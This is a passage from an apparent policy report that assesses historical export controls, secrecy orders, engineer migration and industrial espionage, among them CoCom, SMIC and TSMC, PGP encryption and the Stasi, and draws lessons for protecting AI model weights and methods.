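Opinions of CoCom vary more than the evidence does. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* judges that it essentially worked. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that it failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, citing the advanced submarine propellers that American analysts discovered in 1987. A study published by the Hoover Institution attributes the Soviet lag mainly to internal failures and notes that even research designed to find an effect of export controls found no substantial one. CSET's *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* calls the controls a delaying measure.

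People disagree about whether CoCom worked partly because some judge it by the many controlled items the Soviet Union obtained, and others by how far the country still fell behind. The gap would have been large even without controls. Controls most plausibly contributed to it by limiting a few kinds of hardware. American rules from 1974 allowed the sale of moderately powerful computers but banned the largest and restricted production technology. Weiss, who led the study behind those rules, connects them with the Soviet failure to build a supercomputer. The Academies' panel similarly singled out "keystone equipment", such as precision grinders for ball bearings, because a few such machines can produce large quantities of other goods.

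The panel also commissioned a rough estimate of what export controls cost the United States in 1985, which came to $9.3 billion and nearly 200,000 jobs. The largest item, $5.9 billion, was lost sales to other Western countries, whose buyers wanted to avoid American paperwork. Reduced spending on research and development accounted for another $0.5 billion. The estimate compared the American system with one in which every CoCom member applied the same rules, so it measures the cost of being stricter than allies more than the cost of export controls in general.

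By contrast, a Defense Department study claimed that refusing 79 sensitive applications had saved the United States and its allies $7.3 to $14.6 billion in military spending over 13 years, or roughly $0.6 to $1.1 billion a year. The Academies' panel doubted the figure because the study had not checked whether the Soviet Union could get the same technology elsewhere or make use of it. The study also did not try to count every benefit. Still, the two estimates together suggest that most of the cost came from controlling ordinary goods and most of the benefit from controlling a short list of critical ones. A customs officer told the panel that "chasing after PCs" took up most of his office's time.

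### Engineers who left TSMC

The effects of people and machines are easier to separate in chipmaking, because China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, hired experienced foreign engineers long before it lost access to the best equipment. Richard Chang, who had sold an earlier company to TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, founded SMIC in Shanghai in 2000 and recruited heavily from his former colleagues. TSMC sued for theft of trade secrets. *Semiconductor Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, records that one case went to a California state court. SMIC settled in 2005 for $175 million, lost before a jury in 2009 and settled again for $200 million and a stake in the company. Chang resigned, but SMIC presumably kept most of the know-how.

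Liang Mong-song made the best-known moves between chip companies. He worked at TSMC for nearly 20 years and played a key role in developing its FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that leak less current than flat ones. He left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for promotion, according to AppleInsider's *Former TSMC engineer gave secret process technology to Samsung, court rules*. While still bound by a non-compete agreement, he taught at a South Korean university with links to Samsung, and DV Hardware reports an allegation that he spent the rest of his time teaching Samsung's employees. He then became a chief technology officer at Samsung.

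TSMC sued a former executive for leaking trade secrets to Samsung and won. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) reports that Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. By then Samsung was already making 14-nanometre FinFET chips, so the order came too late to protect that generation of technology. MacTech's *Ex-TSMC employee found guilty of leaking tech secrets to Samsung* (2015) repeats the view that the leak may have helped Samsung catch up with TSMC and pass it.

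Lien and Shen reported in *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?* that Liang moved to SMIC in 2017, where his task was to bring FinFETs into production. The table gives the approximate year each company began making each generation of chip for customers. Generations with smaller numbers are more advanced.

| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Lag in years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 |
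| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 | 3 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | No equivalent by end of 2025 | More than 5 |

Liang's arrival seems to have kept SMIC from falling further behind, and perhaps gained it a year. His two moves suggest that a chipmaker's organisation and equipment matter too, contrary to Business Next, which presents his career as proof that the industry depends on people, not on the machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). He helped Samsung reach the front of the industry when it had a large, experienced organisation and could buy any equipment it wanted, but at SMIC he only helped the company follow the leaders.

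The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has blocked it from shipping them to China since 2019. SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which adds steps, cost and defects. Huawei sold a phone with such a chip in August 2023, which surprised many in Washington. In December 2025, TechInsights took apart a newer Huawei phone and found a chip made with an improved version of that process, but it still fell short of other companies' 5-nanometre chips. Skilled people got SMIC one generation further than most observers had expected, but after that the lack of EUV machines became a greater constraint.

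The United States also tried to withdraw people from China's chip industry. On 7 October 2022 it barred "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) from supporting the development or production of advanced chips at Chinese plants without a licence. The thresholds were roughly 16 nanometres for processors, 18 nanometres for working memory and 128 layers for flash storage. Unlike the deemed export rule, which restricts what foreigners may learn in America, this rule restricted Americans' work in China, even if they used no American technology and shared no secrets.

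Equipment suppliers pulled their American staff out of Chinese plants within days. Some people had to choose between their job and their American citizenship. The *Wall Street Journal* counted 43 Americans among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. One of them, Gerald Yin, founder of the toolmaker AMEC, stayed in charge, and in 2025 the company's annual report listed his nationality as Chinese. For someone like him, the rule cut a tie with the United States without removing the know-how from China.

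Chinese production continued to advance. The flash memory company YMTC, which had lost both American staff and American suppliers' support, was selling chips with about 270 layers by early 2025. Nobody can say how much the loss of staff slowed it, because Washington restricted equipment in the same rule. The cost of the staff restrictions to American companies is also hard to isolate. The toolmaker Applied Materials expected the new rules to cut its sales by up to $2.5 billion in a year, but most of that presumably came from machines it could no longer sell.

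Hiring engineers can slowly make up for a lack of machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Shenzhen team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. ASML had been selling production machines since the late 2010s. If the forecast is right, China will have taken more than a decade to reproduce the industry's most complex tool, even with help from people who had worked on the original.

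South Korea has had similar losses in memory chips. In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul charged former Samsung employees with passing production technology to the Chinese company CXMT. The prosecutors alleged that one of them had copied out hundreds of process steps by hand. Handwritten notes, like Slater's memory, leave no trace in a computer log. In Taiwan the most prominent recent dispute involved an American rival. Bloomberg's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025) reports that TSMC sued a former senior vice president, Lo Wei-jen, over a non-compete agreement and said he had very probably leaked its secrets. Companies want to keep their secrets from all competitors, whereas a government is usually concerned only about some countries.

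China's domestic AI chips remain scarce because its manufacturing lags. According to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, Nvidia, Google and Amazon accounted for 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, and Huawei for a small but growing share.

### Encryption that fitted in a book

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 American law treated most encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a State Department licence. In the 1990s officials readily approved exports of mass-market programs only if their keys were short, usually 40 bits, although versions sold inside the United States could use 128 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer that tries a million a second could try them all in 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would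 take the same computer about 2,300 years.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Friends posted it online, and it spread abroad almost immediately. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann over its export for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. By then US export controls on PGP mattered little, because volunteers in several countries had helped write the second version and released it from outside the United States in 1992. Its main cipher came from Switzerland.

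The rules also treated print and disk differently. In 1994 the State Department decided that a textbook containing encryption code could be exported freely but a disk with the same code could not. PGP's supporters used this distinction to publish the whole program as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read. In 1997 European volunteers scanned and proofread thousands of pages of a later version. This gave them a legally exported copy of the software, which it would have been illegal to email abroad.

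Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the licensing system in court after the government told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge held in 1996 that source code is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use code to express ideas and that the rules gave officials too much discretion to stop them. The full court then withdrew that decision to hear the case again. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and a judge eventually dismissed the case. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but the case left no binding precedent from the appeals court.

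Controls could not stop published encryption from spreading because the program file was the complete technology. The mathematics had appeared in journals in the 1970s. Anyone with a home computer could run the program, copies were perfect and free, and capable programmers outside the United States could write their own. Developers also had good reasons to publish. Users trust a cipher more when experts have failed to break it in public, and a message program is useful only if the recipient has it too.

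The control did affect ordinary products. For most of the 1990s, foreign users of American web browsers got the weak version unless they took some trouble to find a better one. That probably helped American intelligence agencies, although they don't publish what they gained. The control also created business for foreign suppliers. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Weak encryption also outlasted the policy. In 2015, security researchers discovered that attackers could make many websites use the old export-grade keys, which by then were easy to break.

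Model weights are also files, and once a developer has released them, they closely resemble encryption software. Nobody can recall the copies, and a ban in one country does not stop developers in another from releasing models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Exporting them as a printed book would be less practical than it was for encryption code, since at a thousand parameters per page they would fill 2.8 billion pages.

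Controlling weights that a developer keeps private is different from controlling encryption. The developer wants secrecy for commercial reasons, so it and the government are on the same side, unlike Zimmermann and the State Department. The developer can also use its model without anyone else having a copy. The free-speech argument against controls is weaker too, because the Ninth Circuit panel based its ruling on people's ability to read source code, and they cannot read weights.

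The need for chips is a less dependable barrier. PGP ran on a home computer, whereas a model the size of Kimi K3 needs a rack of expensive processors. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. A stolen model would therefore be of limited use to most countries but of considerable use to China, the main target of American controls.

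### What held longest

The barriers that kept determined rivals without a working equivalent the longest in these histories were the Soviet Union's difficulty mass-producing advanced chips and China's lack of EUV machines. Both countries needed production equipment that few companies made, and those companies' governments mostly agreed to withhold it. The necessary skill was spread across many firms, so no single emigrant or stolen archive could supply it, much as Gilli and Gilli found with fighter aircraft. The leaders also kept improving their products, so a successful copy was soon out of date.

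Slater's spinning frame and Zimmermann's program had none of this protection. One person could carry all the essential information, local workshops could build the frame, and home computers could run the program. AI training methods are closer to these two cases, but frontier AI as a whole resembles the durable cases because it needs advanced chips and large, experienced teams.

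## Statistical studies of secrecy, lost contact and espionage

Economists estimate what would have happened without a restriction or theft by comparing many patents, scientists or industries that it affected more with others that it affected less. This works only if both groups would otherwise have developed alike, which is doubtful when governments hide the most important inventions and spies look for the most valuable ones.

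### Eleven thousand secret patents

In July 1940 Congress authorised the US patent office to issue secrecy orders. Over the next five years the office issued more than 11,000, about one for every 25 patents filed, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Recipients could not appeal, and in 1941 Congress added prison terms for those who disclosed their inventions. On 30 November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the orders still in force. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) uses this mass release to study what the secrecy achieved and what harm it did.

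Gross tested whether the inventions had stayed hidden by tracking new words in patent titles. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war, nearly 100 of them from secret patents, and counted how often they occurred each year in other patents and in Google's scanned books. Before 1945, words from secret patents spread no faster than words from open ones. Their use jumped in 1945 and stayed higher until at least 1955. If the inventions had leaked into print earlier, their vocabulary would probably have spread earlier too. Words from patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such jump in the books.

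The results can't be attributed to the orders alone. Other security measures were also in force during the war, and peace made it easier to write about military technology of every kind.

The harm from secrecy was harder to measure because officials had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a summary of an earlier version of the study, explains that a simple comparison of secret and open patents would therefore mislead. Gross instead compared secret patents by filing date, since one filed in 1940 could stay hidden for five years but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Among firms and inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to attract a later citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing for trends among open patents in the same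 field. The difference came mostly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original. Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on work for a few years, but not to have suppressed the ideas permanently.

Gross found no such effect for government contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, and none when he pooled everyone. The citation record is also incomplete, because the patent office began printing references to earlier patents only in 1947. A second test, which traced new words through later patent titles, showed a similar pattern.

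Gross searched five catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms to see whether secrecy kept products off the market. A typical catalogue contained about a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents, but the 1944 and 1946 catalogues contained almost none of those from secret patents. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The evidence comes from a single company, and a term's absence from a catalogue doesn't prove that the product wasn't on sale.

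Firms also moved away from fields where they had received secrecy orders. In the late 1940s, a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there than a firm with hardly any secret applications, after adjusting for prewar activity. For small firms, the gap was 67 points. Across all firms, it was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped patenting. Gross thinks a cut in research is more likely, because large firms reacted less than small ones even though they could have switched to trade secrets more easily. But the fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the overall loss to the country may have been small.

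### Secrecy orders in peacetime

The United States has continued to issue secrecy orders since the war. To measure their effect, *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) identifies 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that were once under a secrecy order.

Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the team studied the older patents that each secret invention built on. They matched these with older patents from the same field and year that had been cited equally often up to then, but whose follow-on inventions were published normally. If publishing an invention encourages others to work on the same problem, older patents should attract less new work when the inventions that built on them are kept secret.

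The team compared 505 older patents held under secrecy orders for more than three years with 1,244 matched patents. While the orders were in force, the affected patents received 1.35 fewer citations, a reduction of 41 per cent relative to the whole-sample average of 3.31. The shortfall was 45 per cent when the team counted citations up to five years after release, so the lost work was not merely delayed. A statistical method better suited to small counts puts the reduction during the period of secrecy at 29 per cent.

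Two further checks support the view that the orders caused the loss. Orders lasting less than a year had no clear effect, which makes sense because the office did not then publish applications before granting them, and examination took at least a year. The loss was concentrated among inventors more than 500 kilometres away. Those nearby probably had other ways of hearing about the work.

Some of the decline may reflect inventors in sensitive fields who kept working but avoided the patent office or received secrecy orders of their own. This can't explain all of it, because the decline also appeared among firms without defence contracts and in fields that never received an order.

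De Rassenfosse and colleagues conclude that the law achieves its aim of making sensitive technology less visible. But they counted only citations by American inventors, so the 41 per cent is a loss to the country that imposed the secrecy. They did not estimate the loss to foreign inventors.

### Scientists cut off by war

When the First World War began in 1914, scientists from the Allied countries and the Central Powers, led by Germany, stopped meeting at conferences, and each side received the other's journals after long delays. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the consequences using censuses of the world's university scientists, papers from 160 leading journals and more than 2.5 million American patents.

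The share of citations going to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to the share going to research from home. Citations to the other camp's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way, so scientists probably didn't cite the new work because they hadn't seen it, rather than because they refused to acknowledge it.

Iaria and colleagues then compared fields by where the best research they relied on had come from before the war. American biochemists had relied on work from abroad, and biologists on work done at home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the other camp also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The most productive scientists lost most, and the damage was at least twice as great for those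 who had relied on the most cited 1 per cent of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent.

War disrupts science in many ways besides delaying journals. The results held when the team allowed each field in each camp its own trend, and when they left out chemists, who did much of the weapons work. Scientists in the dependent fields did not die at a higher rate than others. But anything else that affected only those fields in particular countries could still distort the estimate.

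This is the best evidence that cutting off a rival's scientists can slow them down. But both sides lost contact with each other's scientists, and the estimates combine the effects on the two sides. German scientists had received more than 40 per cent of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, so the Allied boycott also cut the Allies off from the leading scientific country. An American control that ended contact with Chinese AI researchers would carry a similar risk, since American developers use methods that Chinese companies publish.

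When experts move, the country that receives them can gain more than their own work. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2014), Moser, Voena and Waldinger studied chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States. American inventors increased their patenting more in the émigrés' fields than in the fields of other German chemists, largely because the émigrés drew other researchers into their fields. Because the émigrés might have chosen America for its growth in those fields, the economists also used the earlier fields of all the chemists the Nazis dismissed, and still found a substantial increase. A country that keeps foreign experts out loses their effect on other researchers as well as their own work.

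### What the Stasi's informants were worth

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, ran informants in Western companies and universities, partly to obtain technology that the CoCom embargo kept from the Soviet bloc. Between 1968 and 1989, its foreign branch logged 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information in a database, with keywords describing each one. The database survived the fall of the regime, and Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate what the stolen information was worth.

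They sorted the items into 16 industries by keyword and asked whether East German productivity caught up faster in those about which the Stasi had learned more. Their measure was total factor productivity, the *A* in this equation:

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*)

*Y* is an industry's output, *K* its machinery and buildings, and *L* its labour. *A* therefore rises when the industry produces more with the same workers and equipment, for example by using a better process.

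Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. An industry at 40 per cent of the West German level, for example, would have been at about 35 per cent. At an assumed growth rate of 2 per cent a year, East German productivity would have taken about seven years to make up that difference.

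The direction of espionage's effect is more certain than its size, because the estimate changed a good deal as the research developed. In a 2017 version, Glitz and Meyersson put the average gap in 1989 at 189 per cent and calculated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage. They called the overall effect modest, but estimated that in electronics, the Stasi's main target, the gap would have been 562 per cent without espionage instead of 416.

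East German planners may have sent spies after technology for industries they already favoured, which would make espionage look more useful than it was. To reduce this problem, the two economists repeated the analysis using only informants who were active at the start of the period, and again using the sudden loss of informants. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. The stolen information also did not predict productivity gaps between West Germany and other rich countries, as one would expect if it helped only East Germany. The East German statistics could also be unreliable, but they come largely from confidential internal records, which officials had less reason to falsify than published figures.

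A few high-quality items produced most of the benefit. The gains were largest in industries already close to the West German level, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a firm needs related knowledge to use what it learns from outside.

Espionage also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research, because patent applications fell where more stolen information arrived. According to OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for becoming a world leader. Patents are an imperfect measure of research here, since an East German enterprise could hardly patent a process that an informant had copied from Siemens. But the historian Kristie Macrakis reached a similar view from the Stasi's files, arguing that the secrecy around stolen technology clashed with the openness that research needs.

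### What theft costs the victim

Glitz and Meyersson found that East German spying had no effect on productivity growth in West German industry. East and West German firms competed little for the same customers, so a stolen process could help an East German firm without taking sales from West German firms.

Theft may do more harm where firms do compete. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known attempts to steal proprietary information from mostly American companies between 1995 and 2024. They attribute 129 of the attempts to China. Of the 164 attempts, 126 succeeded. Compared with other firms in the same industry, the victims of successful thefts had about 40 per cent less revenue within five years. Their research spending fell by a similar amount, though more slowly, and this estimate is less certain.

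Firms that caught the thief in time, as happened in 38 failed attempts, did not decline, which suggests that spies were not simply choosing companies that were about to decline. Weak security could still explain part of the difference between these firms and those that lost secrets, since a badly run company may be both easier to steal from and more likely to lose sales. The losses were concentrated among firms that claimed high damages, but a company whose sales are already falling has good reason to claim more.

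American exports in the affected sectors fell by 40 per cent over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that successful thefts increased Chinese exports. Chinese exports even rose in sectors where the attempts had failed. Successful thefts may instead have increased sales within China, which export figures exclude. The study also covers only detected and publicised thefts, which may be unusually damaging or unusually clumsy.

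The damage was greatest in industries that spent relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli suggest that stolen technology loses its value quickly in industries where companies keep replacing their technology. If so, one theft of an AI method should hurt its owner less than the average theft in their data, though repeated thefts could still be damaging.

Rivals also learn much without stealing anything. Mansfield asked American firms in 1985 how soon their competitors learned of their development decisions and of how their new products and processes worked. The typical answer was within a year or two. The firms were only estimating what others knew, and knowing how a product works is not the same as being able to make it. Even so, if this much leaks anyway, it is surprising that one theft could reduce a firm's revenue for most of a decade. Either the thieves took things that would not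 have leaked, such as exact recipes and prices, or the 40 per cent partly reflects some other misfortune.

### The estimates side by side

The outsider in this table is the country or firm without the know-how, and the insider is the one that has it.

| Study | Restriction or transfer | Effect on the outsider | Effect on the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | US secrecy orders, 1940–45 | New terms stayed out of print until 1945; enemy knowledge not measured | Less follow-on work for non-contractors; firms left affected fields |
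| De Rassenfosse and colleagues | US secrecy orders on patents filed 1982–2000 | Not measured | About 40% fewer follow-on inventions |
| Iaria and colleagues | Scientific contact between warring camps after 1914 | About 30% fewer papers in the example of US biochemists | Both camps were outsiders to each other |
| Moser, Voena and Waldinger | Chemists' flight from Nazi Germany | More US patenting in the émigrés' fields | German loss not measured |
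| Glitz and Meyersson | Stasi espionage despite an embargo | Productivity ratio would have been 13.3% lower without it; less research at home | No effect found on West German productivity growth |
| Kao and Tadepalli | Theft from companies, 1995–2024 | No clear gain in Chinese exports | Victims' revenue about 40% lower |
| Mansfield | Ordinary company secrecy | Rivals learned within a year or two | Not measured |

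The percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from another does not give the net value of a control. The evidence for harm to the insider is also stronger than the evidence for delay to the outsider, partly because researchers can examine American patents and company accounts but not a rival's laboratories.

### Keeping know-how out of print and keeping it from a state

Gross's word counts detect only leaks that reached print. A foreign government can learn a secret by recruiting an employee or copying a file, and it has good reason not to publish what it learns. Soviet spies obtained the design of the atomic bomb while the public knew nothing about it, so a search of books from 1945 would have wrongly classed the design as a well-kept secret.

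A missing word also doesn't show that a rival lacked the idea. The rival may have had it under another name or worked it out independently. Wartime officials recognised this and could lift an order if they decided the enemy had comparable technology.

Word counts show what happened to most secrets, but a determined state may need only a few. Suppose a spy agency wants 1,000 documents and 10 of them contain most of the value. A control that stops 95 per cent of the documents still lets 50 through, and if the 10 are among them, it has achieved very little. The Stasi's results suggest that this matters in practice, since most of its informants delivered only a handful of items and a small number of good informants produced most of the gain. This gives an AI developer a reason to guard a short list of methods very closely instead of spreading the same effort over everything its staff know.

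The Stasi files come closer to what a government wants to know, because they record what a foreign state received and how its industries did afterwards. But they omit anything that Western firms successfully hid, so they can't show how much the embargo and company security kept back.

### What carries over from wartime

The United States issued most of its wartime secrecy orders after fighting had already cut ordinary trade and travel with the enemy, so an order closed one of the few channels still open. In peacetime the same order leaves many others open, including jobs abroad, academic visits and the sale of products that a rival can take apart. Most wartime orders also ended within a few years, and Gross cautions that longer ones might have had very different effects.

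Scientists in 1914 depended on printed journals, which a blockade could delay. Iaria and colleagues point out that the internet has made research much easier to access, and that the main difficulty now is finding the best work among millions of papers. A break as complete as the one in 1914 would require developers to stop publishing. Leading American AI companies have already cut back heavily on publishing for commercial reasons, so a government control would add less.

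The Barcelona School of Economics summary *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists similar limits to the East German evidence: a planned economy, a broad embargo and spying methods that have since changed. But it argues that centralised states such as China and Russia may turn stolen information into productivity in much the same way. That seems doubtful for AI because Chinese AI companies compete with one another and do a lot of their own research. They can probably use a stolen method better than an East German state enterprise could, and they need it less.

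De Rassenfosse and colleagues' estimate of the harm from secrecy orders is probably the easiest to apply to AI, because the data come mostly from peacetime and the estimate was no different for orders issued after the Cold War. But they warn that it may not apply to secrecy that a company chooses for itself. An AI developer that hides a method can still use it and sell the resulting model, whereas a secrecy order may stop an inventor from selling anything.

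The 40 per cent loss applies to work that would have built on the hidden invention, not to all of a country's research. If 5 per cent of the leader's research would have built on methods hidden by a control, and that part shrank by 40 per cent, the leader's total research would fall by 2 per cent. If the share were half, the total would fall by 20 per cent. If progress slowed in the same proportion, a 3-month gain in the earlier example of a rival that does its own research would last 150 months with the 2 per cent fall and 15 months with the 20 per cent fall.

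## Records of licences, prosecutions and careers

The delay and harm caused by a control on people both depend on how many people it affects. Licence files show which foreign staff were allowed to see controlled technology, court files show who was accused of taking it, and published careers show where researchers trained and where they went next. Nobody designed these records to measure the spread of know-how, so they track people's movements much better than the spread of what those people knew.

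### Licences that officials rarely refuse

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that in fiscal 2001 the Commerce Department approved 822 deemed export applications and rejected 3. Employers file these applications before sharing controlled technology with foreign staff. Chinese citizens accounted for 73 per cent of the approvals. The most common case, a Chinese citizen working with electronics, including semiconductor technology, made up 44 per cent of all the licences.

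Refusals were still rare two decades later. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022) gives the 2020 figures for Chinese nationals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with India, 2022* and *Analysis of U.S. Trade with Taiwan, 2022* each cover five years. The first row of the table counts only applications that the department approved or rejected.

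| Period | Nationality | Applications | Denied |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fiscal 2001 | All | 825 | 3 |
| 2020 | Chinese | 482 | 3 |
| 2018–22 | Indian | 509 | 1 |
| 2018–22 | Taiwanese | 26 | 0 |

Approval rates depend on whether one counts applications that officials return without a decision. CSET makes this point about exports of goods to China, and it also applies to people. In 2022 the Bureau approved 102 applications for Indian nationals, denied 1 and returned 9, so the approval rate was 91 per cent with the returned applications and 99 per cent without them.

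A high approval rate doesn't prove that the rule has no effect. An employer that expects a refusal, or can't wait months for an answer, may hire someone else and never apply. Officials also attach security conditions to nearly every licence, so an approved engineer may see only part of the technology. But a high rate also doesn't show that the rule stops much know-how from leaving, because the rate would be much the same if employers applied only for safe cases and ignored the rule in the others.

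The deemed export system is also small. From 2018 to 2022 the Bureau received between 924 and 1,457 deemed export applications a year worldwide, while in 2022 alone it reviewed 39,045 applications of other kinds.

### Workers without a licence

GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) compared deemed export licences with specialty work visas for people from 13 countries of concern. From fiscal 2004 to 2009, the United States approved about 1.05 million of these visas in computing, engineering and the physical and life sciences. Over the same period, deemed export licences covered 3,178 people from those countries, or about one person for every 330 visas.

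Most of the others probably needed no licence, since ordinary software work involves nothing on the control list. The auditors accepted this, but suspected that many smaller employers had never heard of the rule. Even government agencies misunderstood it. On the Bureau's advice, the National Institutes of Health applied for 37 licences. The Bureau spent 17 months processing the applications, then told the institutes they no longer needed to apply.

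The Commerce Department had little chance of finding the employers who should have applied for licences. In fiscal 2001 it screened about 54,000 visa applications from overseas and picked out 160 cases for its field offices, but had no system for tracking their outcomes. It did not screen people already in the country, such as foreign students moving into their first jobs. About 15,000 people from countries of concern changed their immigration status that year to take jobs that could have involved controlled technology. By fiscal 2009 the department had replaced broad screening with following leads, and it checked only 150 visa applications.

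The Commerce Department also rarely checked whether licensed employers kept to the conditions. Senior officials told GAO that their staff lacked the expertise to judge whether a foreign engineer had helped to design a chip above the permitted threshold, and could not monitor conversations between colleagues. Yet the Defense Department said those conditions were critical to its accepting many applications. Commerce started a monitoring programme in 2006 and dropped it after 2007, citing competing priorities and its budget.

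Penalties were small too. Over the six years covered by the second audit, Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for releasing technology to foreign nationals without authorisation. In 2025 Cadence Design Systems alone paid $95 million for exporting chip design software and hardware to Chinese organisations on a restricted list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. The gap is partly because goods are much easier to follow. Of the 1,840 checks on foreign buyers and users that the Bureau completed in fiscal 2025, 1,786 were on items that had already been shipped. Officials can inspect a machine after it has been shipped, but they have nothing comparable to inspect after an engineer has explained a process to a colleague.

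Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that foreign scientists, engineers and business people had gained unauthorised access to controlled technology inside the United States. The audits can't show how much more technology would have leaked without the rule. To estimate that, someone would need to know which jobs employers left unfilled or gave to Americans because of the rule, what the foreign candidates would have learned, and whether they would have passed it on. Nobody collects data on the first, and the other two can't be observed because those candidates were never hired.

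The Deemed Export Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that the Commerce Department appointed, reviewed the policy in 2007. It thought that controls of this kind could significantly strengthen national security, but that the existing system no longer served its purpose and should be replaced with a simpler one aimed at fewer technologies. It also observed that the other countries in the international export control agreements had no such system and relied instead on visas, intelligence and companies' own protection of their secrets, so American employers faced a burden that their foreign competitors did not.

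### An exemption for chip engineers

In October 2022, the United States issued new rules on chips, the field closest to AI. The rules barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants, but the government chose not to require American companies to obtain a licence before sharing the newly restricted technology with Chinese employees in the United States. Older controls on chip technology stayed in force.

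The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) explains that the agencies, in consultation with the National Security Council, judged that the benefit of foreign talent to national security outweighed the risk that Chinese staff would unlawfully take the technology home. Companies agreed, warning in public comments that licensing would interfere with recruitment, disrupt projects and force them to remove experienced employees. They had an obvious interest in avoiding licensing, but the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which had less reason to care about chipmakers' hiring costs, had also cleared the decision.

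The Inspector General objected that nothing had replaced the licence, but did not dispute the exemption itself. The Bureau relied on companies to limit access and vet their staff because it assumed a leak would hurt them commercially. It had no programme to check whether they did so. Companies, including AI developers, will usually protect a secret only as far as its value to them justifies, and a leak may do greater damage to the country.

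### The China Initiative

Prosecution, unlike licensing, targets individuals after the event and is meant to deter others. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prioritise cases of trade secret theft and economic espionage. The initiative also aimed to find "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers and students whom China might use to gather technology. The department said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state.

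The department never published a full list of cases. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review compiled one from court records and press releases, with 77 cases and 148 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. In 23 cases, a share that grew over time, prosecutors accused academics mainly of hiding Chinese funding or positions. About 88 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Forty defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted. Many of the others were abroad, out of reach of American courts, so the conviction rate was higher among those the department could bring to trial.

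The prosecutions of academics went badly. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with concealing Chinese ties in a grant application, but dropped the case in January 2022 after learning that the funding agency had not required him to disclose them. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of tax offences and of lying about taking part in a Chinese recruitment programme, but not of passing on secrets. Lieber served two days in prison and six months of home confinement. In 2025 he took a full-time post in Shenzhen, China.

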